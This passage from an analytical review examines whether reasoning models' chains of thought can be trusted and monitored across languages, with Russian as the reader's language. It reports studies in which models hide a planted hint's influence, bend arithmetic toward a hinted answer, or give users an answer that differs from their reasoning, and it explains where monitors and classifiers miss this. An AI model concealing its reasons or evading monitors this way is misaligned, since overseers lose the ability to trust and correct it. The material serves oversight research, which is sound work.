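So far the questions have had one correct answer. For open-ended questions, the thinking language can change what the model says. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, gave four models English questions, used an opening phrase to make them reason in one of 15 languages, and then used another phrase to make them answer in English. They collected 15 answers to each question and grouped those that amounted to the same thing. Their score is

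distinct score = (number of groups) ÷ (number of answers).

On one set of 100 questions, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 4.3 different answers out of 15 when reasoning in English (28.6 per cent) and 5.1 when reasoning in Russian (34.1 per cent). The other three models also gave more varied answers when reasoning in Russian. Another model rated the quality of the answers on a scale of 0 to 100. With Russian reasoning, the rating fell only from 96.8 to 96.1 for Qwen3-8B and by about two points for the others.

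The gain in variety tended to be larger for languages whose activations during reasoning were further from those for English, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. Reasoning once in each of the 15 languages usually increased variety further, and gave an average of 6.6 different answers for Qwen3-8B.

More varied answers complicate auditing, though they may be welcome in brainstorming. Xu and Zhang also asked multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and measured how widely the answers were spread, from 0 (always the same option) to 100 (evenly over all options). Qwen3-8B scored 40 with 15 English reasoning chains and 59 with one chain in each language. Making the English sampling more random didn't raise the score (39), so the extra spread probably reflects different tendencies in different languages. An auditor who switches a model's reasoning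 from English to Russian to read it may therefore get different answers from the ones users get.

### Choosing a language for each question

If no thinking language is always best, a system could choose one for each question. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues trained models to do this by contrasting reasoning chains in different languages for the same input, without adding new knowledge. They report that adapting the language helps, but an overseer couldn't know in advance which language the next chain would be in.

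A related choice is whether to show the model an English translation of the question. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) tested two small models on multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English, or in both. The tests covered nine languages, not including Russian, and mostly had the models choose an option without a long chain of thought.

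None of the three modes (the original text, English, or both) was best throughout. On a reading test in Urdu and Yoruba, Qwen3-4B scored 46 per cent with the original text, 85 with English and 82 with both, while Llama 3.1 scored about 44 in all three modes. On harder knowledge questions, showing both languages usually gave the best accuracy but often worsened calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90 per cent confident but right 70 per cent of the time has a calibration error of 20 points. For Qwen3-4B in the mid-resource languages, this error rose from 14 points with the original text to 22 with both.

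Mitra and Agrawal then built a system that starts with the original text and adds English only if the model's confidence is low or its better-calibrated layers strongly favour a different answer from its final one. This improved calibration in most cases. It also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the Urdu and Yoruba reading test from 46 to 71 per cent, but using English every time achieved 85 per cent. The benchmarks supplied the English versions, so the results don't include the cost of translation or the errors it might introduce. Even so, they give little reason to prefer an elaborate routing system when a model reads English much better and a good translation is available.

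### A native chain, a translation or a summary

The Russian auditor can read reasoning the model wrote in Russian, another system's translation of the model's English reasoning, or a Russian summary.

Having a model reason in the reader's language removes the translator as a source of error. It makes sense for easy tasks, or for a model such as *T-pro 2.0* whose developers trained it to reason in Russian. In other cases it can lower accuracy. And if users normally get answers based on English reasoning, an auditor who forces the model to reason in Russian is examining a somewhat different process. None of these studies tested whether readers catch more mistakes in their own language. Qi and colleagues assume that people want readable chains and will trust them more, and they call for user studies to test this.

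Translating the full chain of reasoning leaves the original and its accuracy unchanged, and uses extra tokens only for the chains that somebody reads. But machine translation is imperfect. Barua and colleagues used an automatic scorer, on which 1 means a perfect translation, to rate Gemini 2.0 Flash's translations of English chains. The averages ranged from 0.53 for Marathi to 0.63 for Japanese. An auditor can't tell from such scores whether an error affects a stray phrase or reverses the meaning of a crucial step, so they should keep the English original and have someone check important passages against it. Full translation still seems the best choice for hard problems and for most models that reason best in English.

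A summary is the quickest to read and the easiest to misjudge. Take the earlier chain of thought in which the model recognised that the Volga was longer but decided to answer as the teacher did. Given an English version of it, a summariser might write:

> Модель сравнила длину рек и выбрала Дунай.

("The model compared the lengths of the rivers and chose the Danube.") The Russian is fluent, and both statements are true in a sense, but the summary omits the teacher, who was the reason for the answer. A careful translation would have included the teacher. An auditor who sees only the summary can't detect the omission, however readable the summary is.

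## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer, language by language

Even with a perfect translation of a model's Russian chain of thought, an auditor still needs to know whether the chain affected the answer. A model that has learned the lengths of European rivers can answer «Волга» (the Volga) from memory, and it may not use the comparison it writes out first. Researchers test for this by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Most of this work is in English, but two studies that compared languages found that models often depend more on their written reasoning in languages other than English.

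### Four ways to damage a chain

The model first answers a question in the normal way. Researchers then edit its chain of thought, put the edited version in place of the original and measure how probable the original answer still is. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, used four edits, adapted from tests that Tamera Lanham and colleagues published in 2023:

- They cut the chain short, keeping only the first third.
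- They replaced every character with a dot, which keeps the length but removes the content.
- They had a second model insert a mistake by replacing one word with its opposite.
- They had the second model paraphrase the first three quarters of the chain, and the original model then completed it.

Lanham and colleagues meant paraphrasing to preserve meaning, so that a changed answer would suggest the model relied on the exact wording. But the paraphrases in the newer study altered much of the text and changed the answer in 16 per cent of cases, twice as often as the one-word mistakes did. Resck and colleagues therefore treat paraphrasing as another kind of damage.

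Let z be the probability of the original answer with the original chain, and z′ its probability with the edited one. There are three ways to measure the effect:

Δp = z − z′

Δlog p = log z − log z′

Φ = 1 if a different answer is now the most probable, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model must choose between the Volga and the Danube, and the edit changes "the Volga is longer" to "the Volga is shorter". If the probability of "Volga" falls from 0.96 to 0.24, then Δp is 0.72, Δlog p is 1.39 (using natural logarithms) and Φ is 1. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.15, Δlog p is still 1.39, because the edit has again divided the probability by four, but Δp is only 0.45. Resck and colleagues mainly use Δlog p because models tend to be less sure of their answers in low-resource languages, so the probability starts lower and can't fall as far. If the probability falls from 0.96 to 0.72, Φ is 0 even though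 the edit had an effect, and Δlog p is 0.29.

A large change shows that the answer depends on the text of the chain. This dependence is only one part of faithfulness, because a chain can determine the answer and still omit something that influenced it, such as a hint in the prompt. *Beg to Differ* (2025) examines a separate question, whether the chain logically supports the answer. A chain can be a sound argument for «Волга» even if the model would have given that answer without the chain. An overseer can judge the argument by reading it but needs an experiment to find out whether the answer depended on it.

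### Swapping chains between languages

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of swapping reasoning chains between languages. They had models solve the MGSM word problems in 11 languages, with an opening phrase to make them reason in the language of the problem. They then attached the chain written for a problem in one language to the same problem in another language and asked for the answer immediately.

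With R1-Distill 14B, the language of the reasoning chain affected accuracy far more than the language of the problem. Accuracy was 87 per cent on Telugu problems with Chinese chains, but 40 per cent on Chinese problems with Telugu chains. Russian chains were as useful as English ones. The model scored 87 per cent both on English problems with Russian chains and on Russian problems with English chains. However, a chain for a word problem usually ends with the answer, so the model may have copied it.

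The researchers also translated the chains into English before exchanging them. They report that this usually helped with Swahili and Telugu chains, but their results support this only for Swahili, where the gain was at most three points. Telugu chains mostly did slightly worse when translated. The problem with these chains was evidently their reasoning, which translation can't correct.

### A wrong number in the last sentence

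Zhao and colleagues then damaged the chains in two ways. They removed a third of the chain, or they changed a number in its last sentence. These are the results for English and Russian, where the first four columns of figures give the fall in accuracy relative to the original score, and the last two show how often the model's answer was the wrong number that the researchers had inserted:

| Model | Last third removed, English | Last third removed, Russian | Number changed, English | Number changed, Russian | Wrong number adopted, English | Wrong number adopted, Russian |
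|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 51% | 50% | 87% | 92% | 56% | 69% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 38% | 44% | 26% | 63% | 26% | 53% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 27% | 32% | 16% | 63% | 12% | 54% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 70% | 72% | 84% | 80% | 52% | 56% |
| R1-Distill Llama 70B | 23% | 43% | 44% | 42% | 24% | 33% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their written reasoning in languages other than English. For Russian, this is true of the larger models, but it depends on how the reasoning is edited. In R1-Distill 32B, changing a number did much more damage in Russian than in English, while removing the last third of the reasoning did about the same damage in both. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the last third did much more damage in Russian, while changing a number did about the same in both.

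Nor does reliance rise steadily as the amount of training text falls. In R1-Distill 32B, the changed number reduced accuracy by 63 to 75 per cent in nine of the ten other languages, from Chinese to Swahili. English was the exception. (So was Telugu, but there the model got few problems right to begin with, and removing the last third of the chain more than doubled its score.)

A model that ignores a wrong number may still be reasoning faithfully. If a chain adds 12 and 15 to get 27 and the altered last sentence gives 31, a model that answers 27 has followed the reasoning better than one that answers 31. R1-Distill 32B may therefore be better at detecting errors in English, rather than less dependent on its English reasoning. The similar results for removing the last third fit this explanation.

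The edits also give different impressions of the two Qwen3 models. In nearly every language, the models adopted the wrong number at most 10 per cent of the time. But removing the last third of the smaller model's chain reduced its accuracy by 79 per cent in English and 75 per cent in Russian. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the problems in training, but if the models had memorised the answers, removing part of the chain should have done little harm. It seems more likely that they used the earlier steps to correct the last one.

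### Questions to recall and questions to work out

A model always has to work out the answer to a word problem, but it can simply remember which river is longer. Resck and colleagues compared four subjects that mainly required knowledge (two medical subjects, world religions and global facts) with four that mainly required reasoning (formal logic and three levels of mathematics). They used 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English and in professional translations into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. They tested versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

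The researchers measured resource level as the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens in CulturaX, a public collection of web text. It ranges from 12.45 for English, or nearly three trillion tokens, to 4.63 for Yoruba, or about 43,000. They then fitted a line for each kind of question:

average Δlog p = model effect + subject effect + β × resource level + error.

The slope β is the change in reliance for each tenfold increase in the amount of text. A negative slope means that models rely on their reasoning more in languages with less text.

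| Edit | β, knowledge questions | β, reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Replace with dots | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Insert a one-word mistake | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

The slope was significantly negative on knowledge questions for every edit except cutting the chain short, but it was never significantly negative on reasoning questions. To test significance, the researchers assigned the eight resource levels to the eight languages in all 40,320 possible orders and counted how many gave a slope as steep as the real one. This is a sensible precaution because the line is fitted to only eight languages, despite the thousands of answers.

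English and Yoruba are 7.8 units apart, so a slope of −0.16 predicts that a one-word mistake lowers the log-probability of the original answer by about 1.3 more in Yoruba. The actual difference was 1.2, which means the mistake reduced the probability by a factor 3.3 times as large in Yoruba as in English.

Individual questions show the same contrast. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered in both languages, the mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. Among reasoning questions, it changed the answer only in Yoruba 73 times and only in English 40 times.

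### Four per cent and 35 per cent

A steeper average could mean that more answers depend on the chain, or that the same number depend on it more heavily. Resck and colleagues separate the two:

reliance = (share of answers that the edit affects) × (average effect on those answers).

On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake affected 4 per cent of answers in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba, while the average effect on those answers showed no significant trend. On reasoning questions, the share of affected answers also rose as resource level fell, though about half as steeply, but the average effect shrank, so overall reliance stayed steady.

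The 35 per cent figure includes every answer whose log-probability fell by more than 0.01, a loss of about one per cent of its probability. Far fewer answers changed. In world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the mistake changed 2 per cent of answers in English and about 10 per cent in Yoruba.

Part of the difference may also come from how confident the models were. In English, 93 per cent of answers had a probability above 0.99, compared with 63 per cent in Yoruba. If a mistake divides the odds of an answer by 20 in both languages, an answer at 99.999 per cent falls to 99.98 and the test records no effect, while an answer at 95 per cent falls to 49 and may well change. The test could therefore miss some of the chain's influence in English. Confidence can't explain why the trend is stronger for knowledge questions, because it rose with resource level at nearly the same rate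 for both kinds of question.

### The Reliance Hypothesis

Resck and colleagues explain their results by their Reliance Hypothesis that a model relies more on its reasoning when it has, or can access, less knowledge about the question. If the model can recall the answer, a mistake in the chain need not change its output, but otherwise it has to follow the text. A reasoning question has to be worked out in any language, so the amount of training text should matter less. The difference between the slopes fits this prediction, as it was negative in 11 of the 12 combinations of edit and measure and significant in seven.

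The researchers also expected confidence to link knowledge to reliance. To test this, they added the model's confidence to the regression and checked how much of the slope remained. For one-word mistakes in knowledge questions, the probability of the final answer accounted for 87 per cent of the slope. But three other measures of confidence in the same answer accounted for none of it, and when they measured reliance by Δp instead of Δlog p, the first figure fell from 87 per cent to 17. These percentages are very imprecise, as Resck and colleagues acknowledge, because there are only eight languages and confidence and resource level rise together across them.

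The results also showed a Simpson's paradox, a trend across groups that disappears or reverses within each group. On knowledge questions with one-word mistakes, average confidence and average reliance had a correlation of −0.97 across the eight languages, but the correlation within a language was −0.01. Models relied on their reasoning more in languages where they were less confident, but within any one language, they relied on it no more for their less confident answers than for the rest.

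An overseer therefore can't use low confidence to pick out the answers that depended on the chain. Resck and colleagues say this pattern is expected if the cause lies in the language as a whole. The pattern only partly fits their hypothesis, though, because knowledge also varies from question to question. Even in English, a model knows some facts about religion and not others, and under their hypothesis the answers it doesn't know should be the ones that depend on the chain.

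This may be because the researchers measured confidence after the model had written its chain. By then, the reasoning may have raised the model's confidence from very low to nearly certain. The probability of the answer before any reasoning would better measure what the model remembers, and comparing it with reliance on each question would test the hypothesis more directly.

### How far the result can be trusted

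The Yoruba results come from a minority of responses, because the models produced both a chain of thought and an answer for only 35 per cent of Yoruba questions, compared with 97 per cent of English ones. Aya did both for 4 per cent of Yoruba questions and Llama for 13 per cent. The valid Yoruba answers were right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It is hard to say what purpose a chain of thought serves when a model can barely use the language.

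Leaving out Aya and Llama reduced the difference between the knowledge and reasoning slopes from −0.17 to −0.06 for one-word mistakes, which was no longer significant. The mistakes were also inserted less cleanly in some languages. The second model changed a single word, as instructed, in 67 per cent of English chains and about half of Bengali and Swahili ones, and it sometimes rewrote or shortened the chain instead. Using only the single-word edits reduced the difference to −0.08, which was also not significant. The results for dots are more reassuring, because that edit needs no second model and the difference remained significant in 19 of 21 checks.

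Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the range in resource level, as the other six languages lie within 2.5 units of each other. The questions are also translations of American ones, so a model may have learned less about their topics in Swahili partly because Swahili texts seldom discuss them. Models of this size have learned much less than current ones. A larger model might recall the answers in Swahili too, and its reliance on the written reasoning in Swahili would then fall towards the English level.

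On the present evidence, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Right answers before the reasoning is finished

If a model can answer without its written reasoning, it should be able to give the right answer before the reasoning states it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in 11 languages, including Russian, in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They gave three sizes of R1-Distill the opening part of their own reasoning, starting at 0 per cent and adding 10 per cent at a time, and asked for the answer at each step. They also checked whether the part shown already contained the correct number.

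Let a(r) be the share of problems the model gets right after seeing a fraction r of the chain, and g(r) the share of those in which the answer is already visible. The latent reasoning score is

∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1.

The product is the share of all problems that the model gets right before the answer has appeared in the chain, and the integral averages that share over the chain's length. Suppose accuracy is 20 per cent with no chain, 60 per cent halfway through and 90 per cent at the end, and the answer is visible in none, a fifth and all of the correct cases respectively. The products are then 0.20, 0.48 and 0. Joining them with straight lines and averaging over the length of the chain gives a score of 0.29.

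On the MGSM word problems, R1-Distill 32B scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in Russian, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. In English, French and Chinese, models could often solve about a fifth of the problems on the first attempt without a chain of thought. On AIME problems, the scores fell to 0.06 in English and 0.03 in Russian. On sufficiently hard problems, the model seems to need the written steps in every language.

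Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning, meaning computation in the activations that doesn't appear in the text, is much stronger in high-resource languages. But their score for latent reasoning also rises with accuracy. Averaged over the length of the chain, accuracy was 75 per cent in English, 68 in Russian and 38 in Swahili. Dividing each score by this figure shows that the answer wasn't yet visible in the text in 71 per cent of correct responses in English, 75 per cent in Russian and 79 per cent in Swahili. The model solved fewer problems early in Swahili mainly because it solved fewer altogether, so its lower score there isn't evidence that its correct Swahili answers depended more on the text.

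The partial chains also contain part of the solution. A model that has seen half the steps may only need to do one more sum, so saying that it answered without its reasoning would be misleading. The results with no chain are the clearest evidence of whether a model needs its written reasoning, provided it hadn't memorised the problems.

To check for memorisation, the researchers took problems that a model had solved without a chain of thought and changed one number in each. R1-Distill 32B still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts for 35 per cent of the Russian problems and 32 per cent of the English ones. These figures are upper limits, because about a tenth of the edits did not change the right answer. When the researchers reworded the problems without changing their meaning, the model still solved 90 per cent of the Russian ones and 81 per cent of the English ones without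 a chain of thought. The model clearly relied on memory to some extent, but it must also have done a good deal of calculation in its activations.

The logit lens showed the correct answer becoming more prominent at similar layers in all the languages. The answers were numbers written with the same digits in every language, which weakens this as evidence of a shared process. The activations for Russian and other high-resource languages were closer to the English ones, even when the model got the problem wrong.

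Training also changes how the chain relates to the answer. Nemotron-32B, a model from the same base trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its steps and then kept writing. Its latent reasoning scores were only 0.11 in English and 0.15 in Russian, because the answer was usually visible early. An overseer reading its chains might spend most of the time on text written after the model had reached its answer.

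### Does knowing more mean explaining less?

Together, these results suggest that the more a model knows, the less its written reasoning may explain its answers. The comparison between model sizes in English suggests the same. R1-Distill adopted the wrong number in 56 per cent of cases with 7 billion parameters and 12 per cent with 32 billion. In Russian, the share fell only from 69 to 54 per cent. As with the earlier results, though, larger models may simply be better at catching errors.

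Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested the idea without damaging any chains. They gave models mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, most of which were unsolvable because a necessary fact had been removed or contradicted in the source they used. They trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a problem was solvable, and treated its output as the model's belief. Another model judged whether the written reasoning treated the problem as solvable. They measured faithfulness as the share of responses in which the probe and the judge agreed.

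All the models solved more problems in English than in Greek, but the written reasoning of three of the four general-purpose models was slightly more faithful in Greek. Faithfulness was 61.2 per cent in English and 62.6 in Greek for Gemma 4, and 69.1 and 72.8 for the smaller Qwen3 model. Llama 3.1, which was trained on very little Greek, was less faithful in Greek, at 49.8 per cent compared with 54.4 in English.

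These differences are small compared with the effect of the instructions. On unsolvable problems, telling Gemma 4 that it could call a problem unsolvable raised agreement from 27 to 76 per cent in English and from 29 to 79 per cent in Greek. Many of the disagreements probably arose because the model tried to supply the solution it had been asked for. The probe is also an imperfect measure of what the model believes. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained it on whether each problem really was solvable, so a response can score as faithful just because it is correct.

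The evidence for a trade-off is strongest for facts that a model can recall. It is weaker for mathematics, where the results vary with the model and the test. The evidence also doesn't show that reasoning in a low-resource language is a better basis for oversight. Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in such languages, but that would be true only if the written reasoning also included what had influenced the model and somebody could read it.

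### What to expect in Russian

Russian isn't among the eight languages in Resck and colleagues' study, but Spanish probably has a similar enough amount of available text to stand in for it. Spanish scores 11.57 on that measure, 0.88 units below English. On knowledge questions, the share of answers affected by a one-word mistake in the reasoning fell by 4.4 percentage points for each unit increase, so it should be about four points higher than in English, or roughly 8 per cent instead of 4. If the hypothesis is right, small models answering factual questions in Russian should behave much as they do in English, and such a mistake should usually not affect their answers.

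The direct evidence on Russian comes from mathematics. R1-Distill 32B was about as good at finding answers early in Russian as in English, but it adopted a wrong final number more than four times as often. These findings are compatible because a model that could work out an answer may still copy one that is already written. But the Reliance Hypothesis doesn't predict the second finding, because Russian has plenty of training text and the amount of text should matter least in mathematics.

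How far an auditor can rely on a model's written reasoning probably depends more on the kind of question than on whether the reasoning is in English or Russian. A capable model can compare the Volga and the Danube without writing out the steps in either language, so its written comparison is weak evidence of how it reached the answer. A long chain of reasoning for a competition problem is stronger evidence, because the model can seldom reach the answer without it.

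## Whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from reasoning in any language

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can miss misbehaviour in two ways. The model may leave out the real reason for its answer, as when it based its answer about the Danube on the teacher's remark but wrote only about the lengths of the rivers. Or the monitor may misread the language and overlook an open admission such as «Отвечу, как учитель» ("I'll answer as the teacher did").

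### Planting a hint

Researchers can tell whether a model's reasoning leaves out an influence only if they know what the influence was, so they often introduce one themselves. They add a hint to the prompt that favours a wrong answer, then check whether models that give this answer acknowledge the hint in their reasoning. OpenAI calls these intervention evaluations. Its 2025 tests also included problems with only a few valid solutions, where the monitor had to identify which one the model had used, and tasks where the monitor had to predict something measurable, such as whether the model had cheated. Most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable, though monitors did very badly on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them.

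Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, report a far worse result. They tested 16 models from seven families in 13 languages, using multiple-choice questions such as graduate-level chemistry problems. In their examples the right answer is A and the hint favours C. The simple hint points straight to C. The complex hint assigns numbers to the letters (A = 0, B = 1, C = 2, D = 3) and tells the model that the correct answer is the letter for

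(K + Q) mod 4,

which means the remainder after dividing K + Q by 4. The average "deception rate" was 95.9 per cent, with the strongest failures in low-resource languages. Onyame and colleagues conclude that monitoring breaks down when the language changes.

### What the 95.9 per cent counts

The rate does not mean that models deceived anyone in 95.9 per cent of their responses. It covers only the responses that gave the hinted answer:

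deception rate = (hinted answers where the chain obscures the hint's role) ÷ (all hinted answers).

A model that rarely follows the hint can still have a very high rate of obscuring the reason when it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the hinted answer in 40 of 100 English responses and obscures the reason in 36 of them, while in Swahili it gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 and obscures the reason in 19. The rate is 90 per cent in English and 95 per cent in Swahili, but an overseer faces 36 misleading chains of thought in English and only 19 in Swahili. This could easily happen with the complex hint. Fewer models chose C, the hinted answer, when they received it, and in low-resource languages more of the changed answers were B or D, which the hint didn't favour.

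A model that chooses the hinted answer, C, might have chosen it anyway. If a model picks C on 10 of 100 questions without a hint and on 12 with one, the hint accounts for about two of the 12. In the other ten, a chain of thought that never mentions the hint is accurate, but a rate not adjusted for the baseline would count it as deceptive. The problem is worse in languages where the model makes more mistakes, because roughly a third of random mistakes will be C. It is also likely to be worse for complex hints. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models and found that the rate at which they followed simple hints without acknowledging them was well above the baseline, while the rate at which they followed hints that required computation was close to it.

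### Chains that mention the hint

In many of the chains that Onyame and colleagues count as deceptive, the model discusses the hint openly. They classify 67 per cent of the failures as procedural exploitation, in which the model mentions the hint but manipulates the calculation until it gives C. Qwen3-32B, for example, correctly worked out that the answer to a chemistry question was A. It then wrote that it should apply the answer-encoding instruction, noted that the prompt didn't define K or Q, set both to 1 and submitted C.

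This is bad reasoning, but a monitor could hardly miss the hint's influence. If the 67 per cent is a share of all failures, procedural exploitation makes up about 64 per cent of the hinted answers (0.67 × 95.9). A monitor that only had to report whether the model used the hint would have the evidence in at least those cases. OpenAI's intervention tests use a similar criterion, so the two studies may disagree partly because their definitions differ.

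The hint makes the word "deception" harder to justify. The prompt gives no values for K and Q, so a model that tries to obey has to invent some. The most natural choice is to continue the numbering through the alphabet, which makes K 10 and Q 16. Their sum is 26, and the remainder is 2, which stands for C. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried this first. Its later conduct was more suspicious, because it tried three more interpretations, got D, A and C, and described the two of its four interpretations that gave C as converging evidence.

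What Onyame and colleagues call hint-ignored failures would be much harder to catch. The model leaves out the hint and supports C with altered arithmetic or an invented fact, so a monitor would have to check the chemistry to notice anything wrong. GPT-OSS-120B failed in another way. In its reasoning it derived the right value, dismissed the hint as nonsense and settled on A, but it then gave the user C. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss this, but comparing the option chosen at the end of the reasoning with the one in the answer would expose the mismatch in any language.

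### How much of the failure is due to language

Researchers can blame language for the failures only if they compare the rates with those for English, using the same models and hints. An average across languages isn't enough. If the 13 languages count equally, an average of 95.9 per cent could come from a rate of 47 per cent in English and 100 per cent in each of the other twelve, or from 95.9 per cent in all of them. Onyame and colleagues describe most combinations of model and language as close to the maximum, so the rate in English is probably high too. If so, the study is mainly evidence that models obscure the role of planted hints in every language, and changing the language can raise the rate only slightly because it is already near the maximum.

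Onyame and colleagues also tracked the probability of each answer letter as the model wrote, to see when it settled on an answer. Models often committed to the hinted answer within the first 15 per cent of the text. In GPT-OSS-120B, the simple hint usually put the hinted answer, C, ahead early, while with the complex hint A sometimes rose first before C overtook it. An early lead for C does not amount to a commitment, because a model whose prompt names C will naturally give it some probability before working anything out, and C also competed with A in responses that ended correctly. Still, a reader of the chain would see no sign of this lead, which is why Onyame and colleagues want overseers to monitor activations as well as text.

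### A model can rely on a misleading chain

All this seems to clash with the evidence that models rely more on their written reasoning outside English, which Zhao and colleagues found in mathematics and which Resck and colleagues' Reliance Hypothesis attributes to missing knowledge. But the two kinds of test examine different links:

hint → chain of thought → answer.

Editing a chain and watching the answer tests whether the answer depends on the chain. Hint tests measure whether a reader can see what influenced the chain. Suppose a teacher's remark, given as a hint, leads the model to write "The Danube is 3,700 km long and the Volga 3,500, so the Danube." Swapping the two numbers might well change the answer to the Volga, which would show that the model relies on its chain. The chain would still be misleading, because it doesn't mention that the remark produced the false length. A model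 that knows little in a language might be more prone both to accept a hint and to follow its own text, because it has no knowledge to set against either. Nobody has tested this on one set of models and questions, but the results of the two kinds of test don't contradict each other.

If a chain of thought leaves something out, an overseer can sometimes find it by questioning the model afterwards. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had done little reasoning the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, so a monitor needs to read that as well as the model's reply. An auditor could ask the question in their own language, although a model that reasoned in Russian might not give the same account in English.

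### Judges that change their verdict with the language

The second source of failure is the monitor. Companies commonly use one language model to monitor another, and the closest evidence on how such monitors perform across languages comes from models that judge the quality of answers. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on five tasks, using the same questions and answers in up to 25 languages, with Russian included in four of the tasks. All the answers were correct, so a good judge would have accepted every one.

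They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − P_c) ÷ (1 − P_c),

where P is the observed agreement and P_c is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means that the verdict never depends on the language. Fu and Liu put the average at about 0.3 and conclude that such judges are not yet reliable. (The individual results average lower than that, about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for marks out of five.)

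Kappa, however, makes the judges look worse than they are. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 per cent of the answers in a reading test, where its kappa was only 0.14. When nearly every verdict is "correct", verdicts in two languages will agree 95.4 per cent of the time by chance, so this kappa corresponds to actual agreement of about 96 per cent. The mathematics results are more concerning. GPT-4o accepted 85 per cent of the correct answers with a kappa of 0.24, which corresponds to 80 per cent agreement. It would therefore give different verdicts on the same answer in two randomly chosen languages about one time in five.

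Verdicts in European languages tended to match the English ones more closely than verdicts in low-resource languages such as Telugu did. Larger judges weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. OpenAI found that more capable models generally make better monitors, but it tested how well they detected properties of one model's behaviour, and a monitor could improve on average without becoming more consistent across languages. All five judges are now old models. They judged only correct answers, so the study could measure false alarms but not how often a judge would approve a bad answer in Russian, which also matters for oversight.

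### Safety classifiers and human reviewers

Many companies also screen text with safety classifiers, smaller models trained to label it harmful or safe. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

*CultureGuard* (2025) compares classifiers on its developers' own multilingual test. On users' prompts, Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2, trained on English data, averaged 63.9, while CultureGuard, built on the same underlying model with multilingual data, averaged 85.2. On models' responses the gap was much smaller, 79.0 against 85.5. A chain of thought is also text written by a model, so the results on responses may be the better guide to monitoring, but neither classifier was trained to recognise a model planning to mislead someone.

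Classifiers can also flag harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes classifiers that treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. Such a classifier would flag harmless Russian for being in Cyrillic, so its high detection rate on harmful Russian text would be little evidence that it can recognise harm. A long list of supported languages is also weak evidence that a classifier works well in all of them. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one classifier's developers report coverage of 119 languages, but multilingual training data for these tools relies heavily on machine translations of English examples. Independent tests have found weaknesses, including poor accuracy in Tagalog and difficulty with indirect expressions of hatred.

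Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. *PolyGuard* (2025), which presents a classifier for 17 languages, had three people label each of 50 items per language as harmful or safe, both in the English original and in translation. Agreement between reviewers was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the majority's labels for the originals and the translations agreed at 0.94. Translation apparently changed the verdict far less than changing the reviewer would have. However, the same people labelled both versions, which would have inclined them to give both the same label. Testing whether a Russian reviewer and an English reviewer reach the same conclusion would require separate groups.

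### How an average can hide a weak language

Developers often check a monitor in English and assume that the result holds in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that used GPT-4 to judge Arabic text and, as evidence of its reliability, cited about 85 per cent agreement with human judges on an English benchmark. Another study did compare its judge with experts, but pooled the results for two languages.

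Pooling can hide a great deal. Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that a monitor detects 90 per cent of misbehaviour in English reasoning and 60 per cent in Russian, and that Russian makes up a fifth of the traffic. If misbehaviour is equally common in both languages, the monitor detects

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent

overall, which looks only slightly worse than its performance in English. But out of 1,000 cases of misbehaviour, it misses 80 of the 800 in English and 80 of the 200 in Russian. Half of everything it misses comes from a fifth of the traffic.

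Running the monitor on the same examples in two languages would expose the problem. *MrGuard* (2025) defines cross-lingual consistency as the share of such pairs on which a classifier gives the same label in both languages, and applies this measure to Russian and other languages. The invented monitor could give the same label in both languages on at most 70 per cent of the harmful examples. Consistency is not enough without accuracy, since a monitor that missed the same 40 per cent of harmful examples in both languages would score perfectly on consistency.

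### Translating before monitoring

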